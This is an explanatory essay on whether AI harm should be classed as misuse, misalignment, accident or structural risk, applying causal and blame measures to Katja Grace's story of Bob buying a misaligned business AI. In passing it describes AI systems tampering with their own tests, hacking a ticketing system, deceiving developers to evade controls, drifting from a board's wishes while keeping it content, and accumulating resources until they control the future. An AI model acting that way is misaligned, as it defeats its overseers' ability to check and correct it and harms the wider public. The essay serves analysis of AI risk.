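# Misuse, misalignment or accident: classifying harm that a person and an AI system choose together

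## The labels misuse, misalignment and accident, and the case of Bob

Misuse, misalignment and accident are labels that classify harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by its source. In rough terms, misuse is harm that a person uses an AI system to cause. Misalignment is an AI system acting on goals or values its developers did not intend and would not endorse. An accident is harm that was caused by error and that nobody in charge wanted. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account is misusing the software. A coding agent that tampers with its own tests so that unfinished work looks finished is misaligned. A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits a wall has had an accident.

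The labels are easy to apply when one party is clearly the source of the harm. In *Misalignment and misuse*, the researcher Katja Grace (2020) described a disaster in which no single party is. A businessman knowingly accepts a ruined far future in exchange for a thriving firm, and that future satisfies the strange goals of the AI system he buys. Grace held that such an outcome need not be due to one party's values or the other's. How much of a problem her case is for the labels depends on how people define them and what they want to use them for.

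### What the labels are for

People use the labels to predict threats, to choose safeguards and to assign fault.

Predicting harm requires a list of the ways things could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treats cyberattacks as misuse. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. This was still misuse, however much of the work the AI did, because people set out to do the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a nearly identical list, with misalignment in place of malfunctions. It rates severity on a separate scale, from harm to individuals up to the permanent derailment of civilization, so a label gives the cause of a risk but not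 its size.

The label affects what needs to be examined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper treats misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for any given input. Assessing misuse also requires looking outside the system, at who might attack, what they want and which capabilities an AI system would add to those they already have.

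Shah and colleagues sort harms in order to choose safeguards. They propose to counter bad human actors by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, monitoring for abuse and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They would address a misaligned AI system by improving human oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring.

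The label can affect which safeguards a developer requires. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for its most capable models, the capability thresholds for misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A separate set covers misalignment together with the ability to do machine-learning research. Google requires deployment safeguards before external release when a model crosses a threshold in either set, but it requires them before high-risk internal use only for the second set. Google explains that different kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm in the two cases. That makes sense, because an outside attacker needs outside access, whereas a misaligned model could do damage even if it were used only inside the company. Protecting the model's weights from theft helps with both misuse and misalignment.

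A wrong label can therefore do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Reducing the first risk can increase the second, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, though techniques that don't are possible in principle. A planner who labels a danger misalignment and spends the whole budget on making systems obedient may make misuse more likely.

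### Attribution and blame

The labels cause the most confusion when people assign fault, because the words already sound like verdicts. "Misuse" implies a misuser, and "accident" sounds like an excuse. It is also easy to confuse attribution with blame. Attributing an outcome means naming its source in order to explain it or prevent the next one, while blaming someone means holding them morally at fault.

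In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Talbert uses two cases to distinguish causal from moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome while lacking the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if they had no reason to expect an explosion, it is doubtful that they deserve blame. In both cases, an investigator could give a complete and correct account of what caused the outcome without settling whether anyone was at fault.

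Some institutions have rules that separate finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, determines their probable causes and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. Its regulations state that its investigations are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Other rules protect this separation. A company involved in an accident may lend technical staff to the investigation, but it may not send a lawyer or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Other federal agencies may participate, but not in determining the probable cause. The board also withholds some voluntarily provided safety information if disclosing it might discourage people from providing it. The board's investigation normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies,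 but the separation is limited because the law makes different provision for suspected crimes.

AI has nothing so settled. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list finding causes, improving accountability and preventing recurrence together as the benefits of collecting and analysing incident reports. They distinguish schemes that classify why an incident happened from those that classify what harm it did, and accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They think this is a minor problem for classification, since a database can hold several schemes at once, as the AI Incident Database does. Disagreement matters more for legal definitions, because they determine obligations. For example, SB 53, California's law on frontier models, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls,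 outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident, normally within 15 days, even if nobody has been harmed. An engineer's finding about why a model behaved as it did can therefore trigger a legal duty.

Not every philosopher would separate attribution from blame so sharply. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward so that people behave better. On his view, blame is a means of prevention and lies close to attribution. J. J. C. Smart later defended a similar position. R. Jay Wallace objected that Smart's account omits the backward-looking attitude that blame involves toward the particular person who did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a harsher difficulty. If only the good effects of blaming matter, it may in exceptional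 cases be justified to treat someone as guilty when everybody knows they are innocent. That seems reason enough to keep separate words for attribution and blame. The easiest way to prevent a disaster may well be to change the conduct of someone who did nothing wrong, and it should be possible to recommend the change without accusing them.

### Three sets of definitions

Writers who use these labels sort cases by different criteria. Grace sorts by who wanted the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, look at whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. Shah and colleagues sort by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and they judge misuse and misalignment against the intent of the developer, meaning the company or person that builds the system.

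| | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Grace | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice | The people involved wanted the bad outcome | A user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent |
| Misalignment | No separate label | The AI wanted the bad outcome and its human creators did not | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent |
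| Accident or mistake | An AI system behaves in unintended ways and harm results | Those in power did not want the bad outcome, but it happened anyway through error | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the AI system did not know would follow |
| Structural risk | AI changes the environment and incentives in which people act, or existing incentives push people into risky uses of AI | No separate label | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm |

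When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts used only two labels, misuse and accident. An AI system with unwanted goals would presumably have counted as an accident, since it behaves in ways that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when either a person abused the technology or a system failed. The remedies that come to mind then also concern a single agent, such as taking away the malicious person's access or having the engineer be more careful.

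Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

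AI can alter the structure. If it let one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not involve AI. Structure can also alter what people do with AI. When an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators at first suspected its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. The crash was an accident, but a list of technical faults would omit these pressures, which are most of the explanation.

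Shah and colleagues adopted the category of structural risk but defined it more narrowly, as one of four areas that each have a different driver. In misuse, the user is an adversary, as when a hacker has an AI system attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary, as when it gives confident answers that survive human checking but that it knows, in a very broad sense of "know", to be wrong. Mistakes come from the complexity of the world. For example, a system that runs a power grid may overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture. No human or AI system intends them, and their causes build up slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. In one of their examples, AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until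 humanity gradually loses control.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat structure as a perspective that can be applied to any incident, including one that also counts as an accident. The Uber crash is one of their main illustrations, but Shah and colleagues would probably not count it as a structural risk, since a single safety control, the emergency brake, would have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment in terms of the developer's intent, so neither definition covers a developer who builds an AI system to hurt people and succeeds. The harm is what the developer intended. By Grace's definition, it is clearly misuse. The gap is understandable in a paper about what a well-meaning developer can do to make its own systems safe, but it limits where else the definitions can be applied.

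The wording varies even within one company. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post in which Google DeepMind announced the paper, uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". It also defines misalignment more loosely, as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. For example, a system asked for cinema tickets might hack the ticketing system to get seats that other people already occupy. This definition mentions neither harm nor knowledge, so a system could count as misaligned before it hurt anyone.

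The definitions also differ over people who foresee a harm without aiming at it. Grace's misuse requires people who wanted the bad outcome. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, unethical use is enough, and much unethical conduct consists of going ahead despite knowing that others will be harmed. The person in Grace's own example foresees the harm and goes ahead without aiming at it.

### The case of Bob

Grace imagines autonomous AI systems that plan business strategy. They are profitable, and many companies adopt them. Over the long run the systems accumulate resources and influence, and their actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed nominally. The businesses keep succeeding by the systems' measure, but that measure doesn't require that anyone enjoy the proceeds or that the success do any good. Grace calls the resulting future worthless.

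Bob owns a business and is deciding whether to get one of these systems. His firm will thrive with it and struggle without it, and the difference will change his life. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably does not hesitate, and compares him to businesses that run petrol vehicles even though the people involved sincerely believe climate change will be a massive catastrophe in hundreds of years. In the end, the systems put all the resources of the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century businesses.

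Grace sees some case for each of the labels misuse, misalignment and accident. The outcome satisfied the AI systems' strange new values, which points to misalignment. It also sounds like misuse, since it came about only because people like Bob chose it. Grace stipulates that they chose it knowingly, and Bob preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. And in a society of many people, it may have been an accident that such a decision fell to Bob at all. The makers of the technology, or the legislators who could have regulated it, may never have meant to let individual business owners decide the far future.

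Grace concludes from this that outcomes in general result from the interplay of choices driven by different values, so it does not always make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. In her account, AI technology created a new option, in which Bob has a great business and the AI gets the future. This option was better for Bob than what he had before, and better by the AI system's values, which the same technology had brought into existence, but it was worse for the rest of the world. Bob and the AI system "chose it together", and the choice required Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned. She considers this a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy, not a strange corner case.

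The comparison with petrol vehicles supports that last point, even though the story's setting is distant. Every day, buyers weigh a large private benefit against a remote harm that falls mostly on others, and they need no malice to buy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a year earlier, had listed new trade-offs between private gain and public harm among the things to look for from a structural perspective. None of Grace's three labels is structural, and she tells the story as a choice by Bob and an AI system, with everyone else in the background.

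Her post is only a few paragraphs long and leaves much unsaid. She does not say what the developers of the business systems intended or told their customers. No AI system in the story lies to Bob or resists him, but she does not say what the systems know about the effect they will have on everyone else. She also does not say how much difference one Bob makes among the many owners who face the same offer. Bob "suspects" the outcome when he buys, but by the time she assigns the labels he has chosen it "knowingly".

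These gaps matter because anyone who asks which label fits is asking several things at once.

- **Who caused it?** Bob bought the system, its makers sold it, legislators allowed the sale, other firms bought systems as well, and the systems themselves gathered the resources over centuries.
- **Who knew about it, and who wanted it?** Bob had his suspicion and wanted a good business. The systems wanted businesses to succeed nominally.
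- **Whose values did it serve?** Bob got the life he preferred, and the AI systems got the universe.

The answers to the three questions may be different people. Someone can cause a disaster unknowingly, like the adult at the switch, or foresee one and gain from it without being able to stop it. How much of the blame belongs to Bob, and how much to the people who built and permitted the systems, depends on the answers.

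## Which choices caused the outcome

People usually look for the cause of a disaster by asking what would have prevented it. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use this test, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains that most recent philosophical definitions of causation start from the same idea. The paper separates general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about one event, such as that a man's thirty years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year. Bob's case calls for a claim about one event, so even if misaligned AI were a common cause of disasters, that would not show it caused this one.

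### One owner and one AI system

Suppose that Bob is the only possible buyer. He may or may not care about the long-run future, meaning that he would turn down a system he expected to ruin it. The AI system may be intent-aligned and try to do what Bob wants, or it may be misaligned and pursue the nominal success of businesses.

| | The AI system is intent-aligned | The AI system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
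| Bob cares about the long-run future | No disaster: Bob buys the system and it serves him | No disaster: Bob refuses to buy |
| Bob does not care | No disaster: Bob buys the system and its gains belong to him | Disaster: Bob buys the system and it ends up with everything |

Only one cell in the table contains a disaster, and changing either Bob's values or the system's values alone would prevent it. Both are therefore but-for causes, and the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This is the same point as Grace's remark that the choice needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

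*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. The lightning and the match are each but-for causes if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, but neither is if the wood is dry and either would have been enough. Bob's disaster is like the fire in wet wood, because it needed both his choice and the AI system's.

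Comparing how much each party did doesn't break the tie. Bob only bought some software, while the AI systems spent centuries accumulating resources, but the outcome depended on both. Similarly, a match is much smaller than a bolt of lightning, yet the fire in wet wood depends on it just as much. More elaborate definitions don't break the tie either. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an influential definition of causation that has gone through three versions, and Halpern proves that any single but-for cause counts as a cause under all of them. Classifying the disaster as misuse rather than misalignment, or the reverse, therefore requires a reason other than that the outcome depended on one party's choices.

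### Solving either problem would be enough

One reader of Grace's post used this tie to defend the labels. The reader argued that Bob's story would go well if people solved either the problem they normally think of as misalignment or the one they normally think of as misuse. The reader concluded that the labels are worth keeping even for disasters that don't fit neatly under one of them.

This is a good reply if the labels are for planning. Calling a disaster "misalignment" then means that aligning the system would have been enough to prevent it, and doesn't identify where the disaster came from. Two labels can therefore apply to one disaster without contradiction, and an engineer who has no influence over Bob's values can still work on aligning the system. The reply doesn't refute Grace's main claim, which was only that an outcome need not come from one party's values. It also assumes that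 the other three cells of the table are safe.

Another reader doubted the cell in which Bob doesn't care and the system is aligned. The reader argued that solving intent alignment would not stop Bob from deploying a business-strategy system, and would probably make him more eager to, because the system would really be trying to help his business. A commenter replied that an aligned system would ultimately hand control of its resources to Bob, and that this did not seem to lead to a worthless future even if every human deployed such a system.

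The answer seems right for the disaster Grace described, which requires both that Bob adopt the system and that the system be misaligned. Aligning the system makes Bob more likely to adopt it but removes the second requirement, so his enthusiasm does no harm. He wants a thriving business because it will change his life, and a system trying to give him what he wants has no reason to fill the universe with businesses that benefit nobody.

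The doubt is stronger if researchers solve alignment only partly. If half of these systems are misaligned and 30% of owners are willing to buy one, the chance that a given owner ends up with a misaligned system is 15%. If research then cuts the misaligned share to 20%, and the systems earn a better reputation so that 90% of owners buy one, the chance rises to 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how partial progress on alignment could increase the danger, even though a complete solution would remove it.

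The aligned cell is also safe only from this particular disaster. If AI systems faithfully deliver the world's resources to the people who own businesses, everyone else may fare very badly. Claims about causes, prevention and blame all need a fixed outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of a man beside a lever. If he leaves it alone, six people die. If he pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If he leaves the lever alone, he bears some blame for the sixth death, which he could have made less likely, and none for the other five, which he could not. In the same way, aligning Bob's system prevents the future in which AI systems own everything, but may do nothing to prevent one in which a few people do.

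In the remaining cell, Bob cares and the system is misaligned. This case is safe only if he knows what he is buying, because even a kind and far-sighted Bob will buy the system if he mistakes it for an ordinary planning tool. Solving misuse therefore takes more than improving Bob's values. Either he has to learn what the system will do, or somebody has to stop him from getting it.

### Competitors who will buy it anyway

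A comment on Grace's post pointed out that Bob doesn't decide the future, although the table is set up as if he did. Other people will use the AI even if he refuses, so he is choosing between a world where his business succeeds and AI takes over later, and one where his business fails and AI takes over anyway. The cell where Bob cares and the systems are misaligned then also ends in disaster. His indifference is no longer a but-for cause, and the same is true of every other owner's indifference.

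The reply that solving either misuse or misalignment is enough now holds only if "solving" means changing enough owners, or fixing enough systems, at once. Changing Bob alone achieves nothing, and an aligned system in his office protects nobody from the misaligned ones in his competitors' offices.

The same commenter suggested that Bob might welcome a contract banning such AI, as long as it also bound every other owner. The commenter suspected that most people who really expected AI to take over would sign, and that most opponents would be people who thought a takeover unlikely, perhaps because their incentives had led them to deceive themselves.

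If that is right, Bob's purchase reveals very little about his values. It shows that he would rather do well than badly in a doomed world, as nearly everyone would. But the Bob in Grace's example prefers the ruined future, so he would refuse the contract. A Bob who would gladly sign it is much harder to call a misuser, even though he makes the same purchase.

Competition may also affect how well aligned the systems stay. Some AI researchers imagine a company whose board regularly checks that its automated chief executive is doing what the board wants. Because the checks are slow and rivals are dropping theirs, the board tells the system to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it. Other researchers reply that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is clearly misaligned, whatever pressures produced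 the drift. A properly aligned system would warn the board where this was leading, and similar systems would warn governments that have the power to intervene. Both sides could be right about the causes, because the drift would not have happened without competition, and systems that stayed aligned without supervision would have prevented the disaster.

### Causes when no single choice was decisive

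When the story includes competitors, the but-for test gives an odd result. The disaster happened because firms bought AI systems, yet by this test no single firm's purchase caused it. The test has the same problem with elections. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, imagine that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so no vote is a but-for cause of his victory. They admit that people describe the cause in such a case as somewhat diffuse, but it would be strange to conclude that the votes had nothing to do with his victory.

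The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this conclusion, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern states it, an event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of events that all happened and that together are sufficient for the outcome, but would not be sufficient without that event.

Suppose that ten firms adopt misaligned business systems and that six adopters are enough to cause the disaster. Bob's purchase and any five others are sufficient, but those five are not sufficient without his, so his purchase is a cause under the NESS test. The same reasoning applies to the other nine firms. Under the but-for test, Bob could say he made no difference, because the other nine purchases would have been enough. The NESS test avoids this result because it is applied to a set of only six purchases, leaving out the other four.

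The weak point is the word "sufficient", which Halpern illustrates with a poisoning that Wright also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David's shot killed her, but poisoning the tea and drinking it still look like a sufficient set for death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause as well. Wright answered that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this does not make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way, and that the list of conditions has no obvious end. It might also have to rule out immunity to the poison, for example, or an antidote.

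Bob's case has the same difficulty. Six purchases cause the disaster only if the electricity stays on, no government confiscates the systems, and nobody finds a way to shut them down. Someone has to decide which of these conditions belong in the set. The order of events matters too. If a single rival's system had seized control within ten years, when Bob's had only written marketing plans, his purchase would resemble the poisoned tea.

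Pearl liked the intuition behind NESS but thought it needed a more exact language. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright is sceptical of attempts to rebuild causation with Pearl's equations. It argues that he is too sceptical, because the equations can express the NESS test without turning it into a but-for test.

In Halpern and Pearl's approach, the analyst lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. The analyst can then set a variable to a different value and work out what follows. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so it fails the but-for test.

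Halpern's 2015 version of the definition handles this by holding some facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy never threw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle and, given her throw, the bottle breaks whether or not he throws. Under the full definition, a set of facts is a cause of an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, if changing those facts while holding some group of other facts fixed would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller set of those facts would pass the same test.

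Under this version Bob's purchase is not a cause by itself, because the other nine firms bought their systems and the definition doesn't let the analyst suppose otherwise. Preventing the disaster would require at least five firms not to buy, leaving five adopters. Any five purchases together are therefore a cause, and Bob's is part of one. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition. The original version lets the analyst give other variables values they never had. If four other firms had stayed out, six adopters would remain and Bob's choice would decide the outcome, so the original version counts his purchase as a cause by itself.

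Experts have not agreed on a single definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021) writes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that Pearl's work inspired dozens of variations. Pearl tried both to capture the NESS intuition and to give sensible answers in problem cases. The later definitions pursued only the second aim, which Beckers thinks cannot produce a consensus by itself. Beckers combines the two aims to produce twelve more definitions, and prefers one of them. The disagreement matters less in Bob's case, because he has some causal part in the disaster under the NESS test and both versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition described here. So "they would have done it anyway" does not remove him from the list of causes.

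### Ten firms, and one model or ten

Being one cause among ten still seems different from being the only one. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the factor. A but-for cause scores 1, because no other changes are needed, and something that is not a cause scores 0. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his voters scores 1. If he wins 11–0, each scores 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive.

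With ten adopters and a threshold of six, Bob's purchase would be decisive only if four other firms stayed out. He and the other nine adopters each score 1/5.

| Firms that adopt, when six are enough | Other firms that must stay out before one firm is decisive | Degree of responsibility of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 100 | 94 | 1/95 |

A score measures how close a firm came to being decisive, so the scores need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 when six firms adopt and to 2 when ten do. The score would be a perverse measure of fault, because Bob could lower his by persuading more of his rivals to buy. Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a complete account of fault. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they consider necessary for moral questions.

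The AI systems can be scored too. Suppose all ten firms run copies of one misaligned model. Aligning that model would prevent the disaster whatever the firms did, so its misalignment scores 1, five times as much as any firm's decision to buy. Someone looking at these scores would probably classify the disaster as misalignment. Now suppose the firms do the same thing and the same disaster follows, but each firm runs a separate model, trained by a different developer, and all ten happen to be misaligned. Aligning one model would leave nine misaligned, which is more than enough to cause the disaster. Four others would have to be aligned before that one became decisive, so each model's misalignment scores 1/5, the same as each firm's decision to buy.

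Halpern found this kind of sensitivity in block voting. One voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support Mr B. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, only the larger voter is a cause of the victory. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter is also a cause, because the other 3 votes would be decisive if the larger voter split 4 to 4. The smaller voter's score is then 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand.

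Business systems can reproduce the pattern. Suppose seven of the ten firms use one misaligned model and three use another. Aligning the popular model would leave three misaligned systems, too few for a disaster, so the popular model scores 1. The other model's score depends on what the analyst allows to vary. If only the two models can change, it scores 0, because its three customers can never make the difference. If the firms' purchases can change too, two of the popular model's customers could decide not to buy it. The remaining five would be too few for a disaster on their own, so the other model's three customers would make the difference, and that model scores 1/3.

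Halpern considers several changes to the score, such as counting some variables more heavily than others, or making the score fall faster, as 1/2 to the power of N, which would give each of the ten firms 1/16. None of these changes determines how many AI systems there are. Ten copies of the same weights are presumably one model, but it is harder to say how many models there are when ten firms have each adapted their own version from a common base.

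Halpern accepts that there may be no uniquely right set of variables, and regards this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which description of the world is better. For preventing disasters, it is reasonable to treat whatever one decision could change as one variable. The ten firms' models then count as one if a developer can retrain the base model and push the correction to all of them, and as ten if each firm would have to repair its own version. Chockler and Halpern point out that their score can also measure how well a system tolerates faults, since nothing else makes up for the failure of a component with a score of 1. A shared model is that kind of component, but it also gives anyone trying to prevent the disaster a single place to intervene.

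### When "structural" is the better label

Whether the firms use one model or ten also affects whether Bob's disaster is a structural risk. Shah and colleagues in effect define a risk as structural when every person and every system, taken separately, fails the but-for test. The disaster meets this definition if ten firms use ten separate models, but not if they share one, because aligning that model would have been enough to prevent it. The original story, with one Bob and one AI system, doesn't meet the definition either.

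The definition, applied strictly, gives erratic results near the threshold. If exactly six firms adopt, each of them could have prevented the disaster by refusing, so the disaster is not structural. If a seventh firm joins, the disaster becomes structural, although the incentives are the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser definition, which concerns the level of risk, works better in such cases because anyone assessing the risk beforehand would expect another firm to replace any that dropped out.

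"Structural" is the better label when the useful remedy is to change many people's behaviour together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that legislatures, regulators and courts can do this within a country, provided they have the resources and competence, but that no authority stands above competing countries. They quote the American defence policymaker Robert Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at an operational disadvantage against machines, and Bob could defend his purchase in almost the same words.

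Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to account mathematically for the possibility of acting together. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and if at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each man expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Friedenberg and Halpern start from a formula by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which measures an action's blameworthiness by how much it raised the probability of the bad outcome, with a reduction if the alternative would have been burdensome. Each fisherman thought the fish would almost certainly die whatever he did, so the formula assigns him almost no blame, although the group plainly killed the fish.

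Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate the group's blameworthiness by comparing what happened with what the group could have arranged. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination was practically impossible and the group's blameworthiness is near zero. It may be high if they could have agreed on fines, installed sensors or persuaded politicians to cap the catch, even if they would never have wanted to do these things. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each member adds to every possible subgroup.

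Some invented figures show how this weakens Bob's excuse. Suppose he believes that the chance of disaster is 99% if he buys and 98% if he doesn't, and that refusing would cost him 60 on a scale where 100 would excuse anything. His blameworthiness as an individual is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004. Suppose also that an agreement among all ten firms would cut the chance to 19% at a total cost of 20, which is low because no firm would fall behind the others. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Divided among ten identical firms, it comes to 0.064 each, sixteen times Bob's individual score. His share is higher because the group calculation takes into account the contract he would have been happy to sign. Friedenberg and Halpern caution that their measure matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". The result also depends on how hard an agreement would have been to reach,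 which is usually the disputed point when firms compete.

Harms that involve many AI systems can take forms other than the threshold in the ten-firm example. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates behaviour that arises when one AI agent is given tools, memory and freedom to act from behaviour that arises when agents communicate with, imitate and influence one another. Bob's systems, as Grace describes them, could each have accumulated resources alone. But ten systems might be harmless in isolation and disastrous together, and an inspector who tested each model separately would then find nothing to fix. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that most safety research studies the alignment, robustness or interpretability of a single system. It also lists selection pressure as a source of risk, since the people who train, choose and deploy AI agents can unintentionally favour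 bad behaviour. If owners keep whichever system brings in the most business, over the years they may select the systems best at acquiring resources. The owners would then be among the causes of the misalignment, and the two sides of the original table would not be independent.

### Makers and legislators

The makers and legislators who left the decision to Bob can be causes under the same tests. If only one company could have built these systems, its refusal to sell them would have prevented the disaster, so the sale scores 1 no matter how many firms wanted to buy. If other developers were about to release something similar, the company can say that its refusal would have changed nothing, which is Bob's defence with developers in place of owners.

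If legislators caused the outcome, they did so by failing to act, which the causal tests allow. Halpern applies the NESS test to a case in which one doctor treats a patient on Monday and another does not treat him on Tuesday, and both the treatment and the lack of treatment can be causes. If a ban would have kept at least five of the ten firms from adopting, the absence of a ban is a but-for cause of the disaster. This is true even when the disaster is structural in Shah and colleagues' sense, unless a legislature counts as one person.

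The score again depends on whether we count a group as one agent or as many. Suppose a bill to ban the systems needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 and fails by 40 to 60. The legislature as a whole scores 1. Each member who voted against the bill scores 1/11, because ten others would also have had to switch for that member's vote to decide the outcome. Such a member can tell the voters that the bill was going to fail anyway, which is as true as Bob's claim to them that his rivals were going to buy.

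The bigger problem is that an outcome has too many but-for causes. Bob's disaster would not have happened without the power companies, or the inventors of the computer chip, or Bob's parents. An analyst can shorten the list by leaving variables out of the model, but that choice can decide the answer in advance. Halpern notes that a model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer. Likewise, a model with variables only for Bob and his AI system can never show that the lack of a law was a cause of the disaster.

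Halpern's review also describes a more refined definition that takes into account what is normal or typical, because people's judgments about causes depend on it. That would explain why legislators belong on the list and power companies don't. Supplying electricity is normal, while allowing the sale of a product that will end human control of the future would be a startling failure by people whose job is to regulate such things. Whether legislators count as a cause then depends partly on a view about what they ought to do. Something similar happens in law when the question is how far someone departed from a legal standard.

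### A causal model of people and AI deciding together

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt these tools to decisions that a person and an AI system share. In their main model, an AI system judges a case and reports a level of confidence. If its confidence is high, its judgment becomes the decision. If its confidence is low, it flags the case for a person, who decides after seeing the case and the system's output. The paper compares this arrangement with one in which a person decides everything.

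An error is avoidable if the person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. Qi and colleagues hold the AI system and whoever designed the flagging mechanism responsible for avoidable errors, and the person responsible for inevitable errors in flagged cases. Surprisingly, they hold the AI system and the designer responsible for inevitable errors in unflagged cases, even though asking for help would have made no difference. Their reason is that a responsible AI system should always consider whether a person could help.

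The model was tested on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A stronger image-recognition network stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one stood in for the AI assistant. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone and 0.831 for the combined system. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the assistant had flagged only 2 of the 85. Under the model's rules, the assistant and its designers were responsible for the other 156 errors. More than half of those 156 would have happened anyway, so most of the responsibility in this example comes from a standard of conduct and fails the but-for test.

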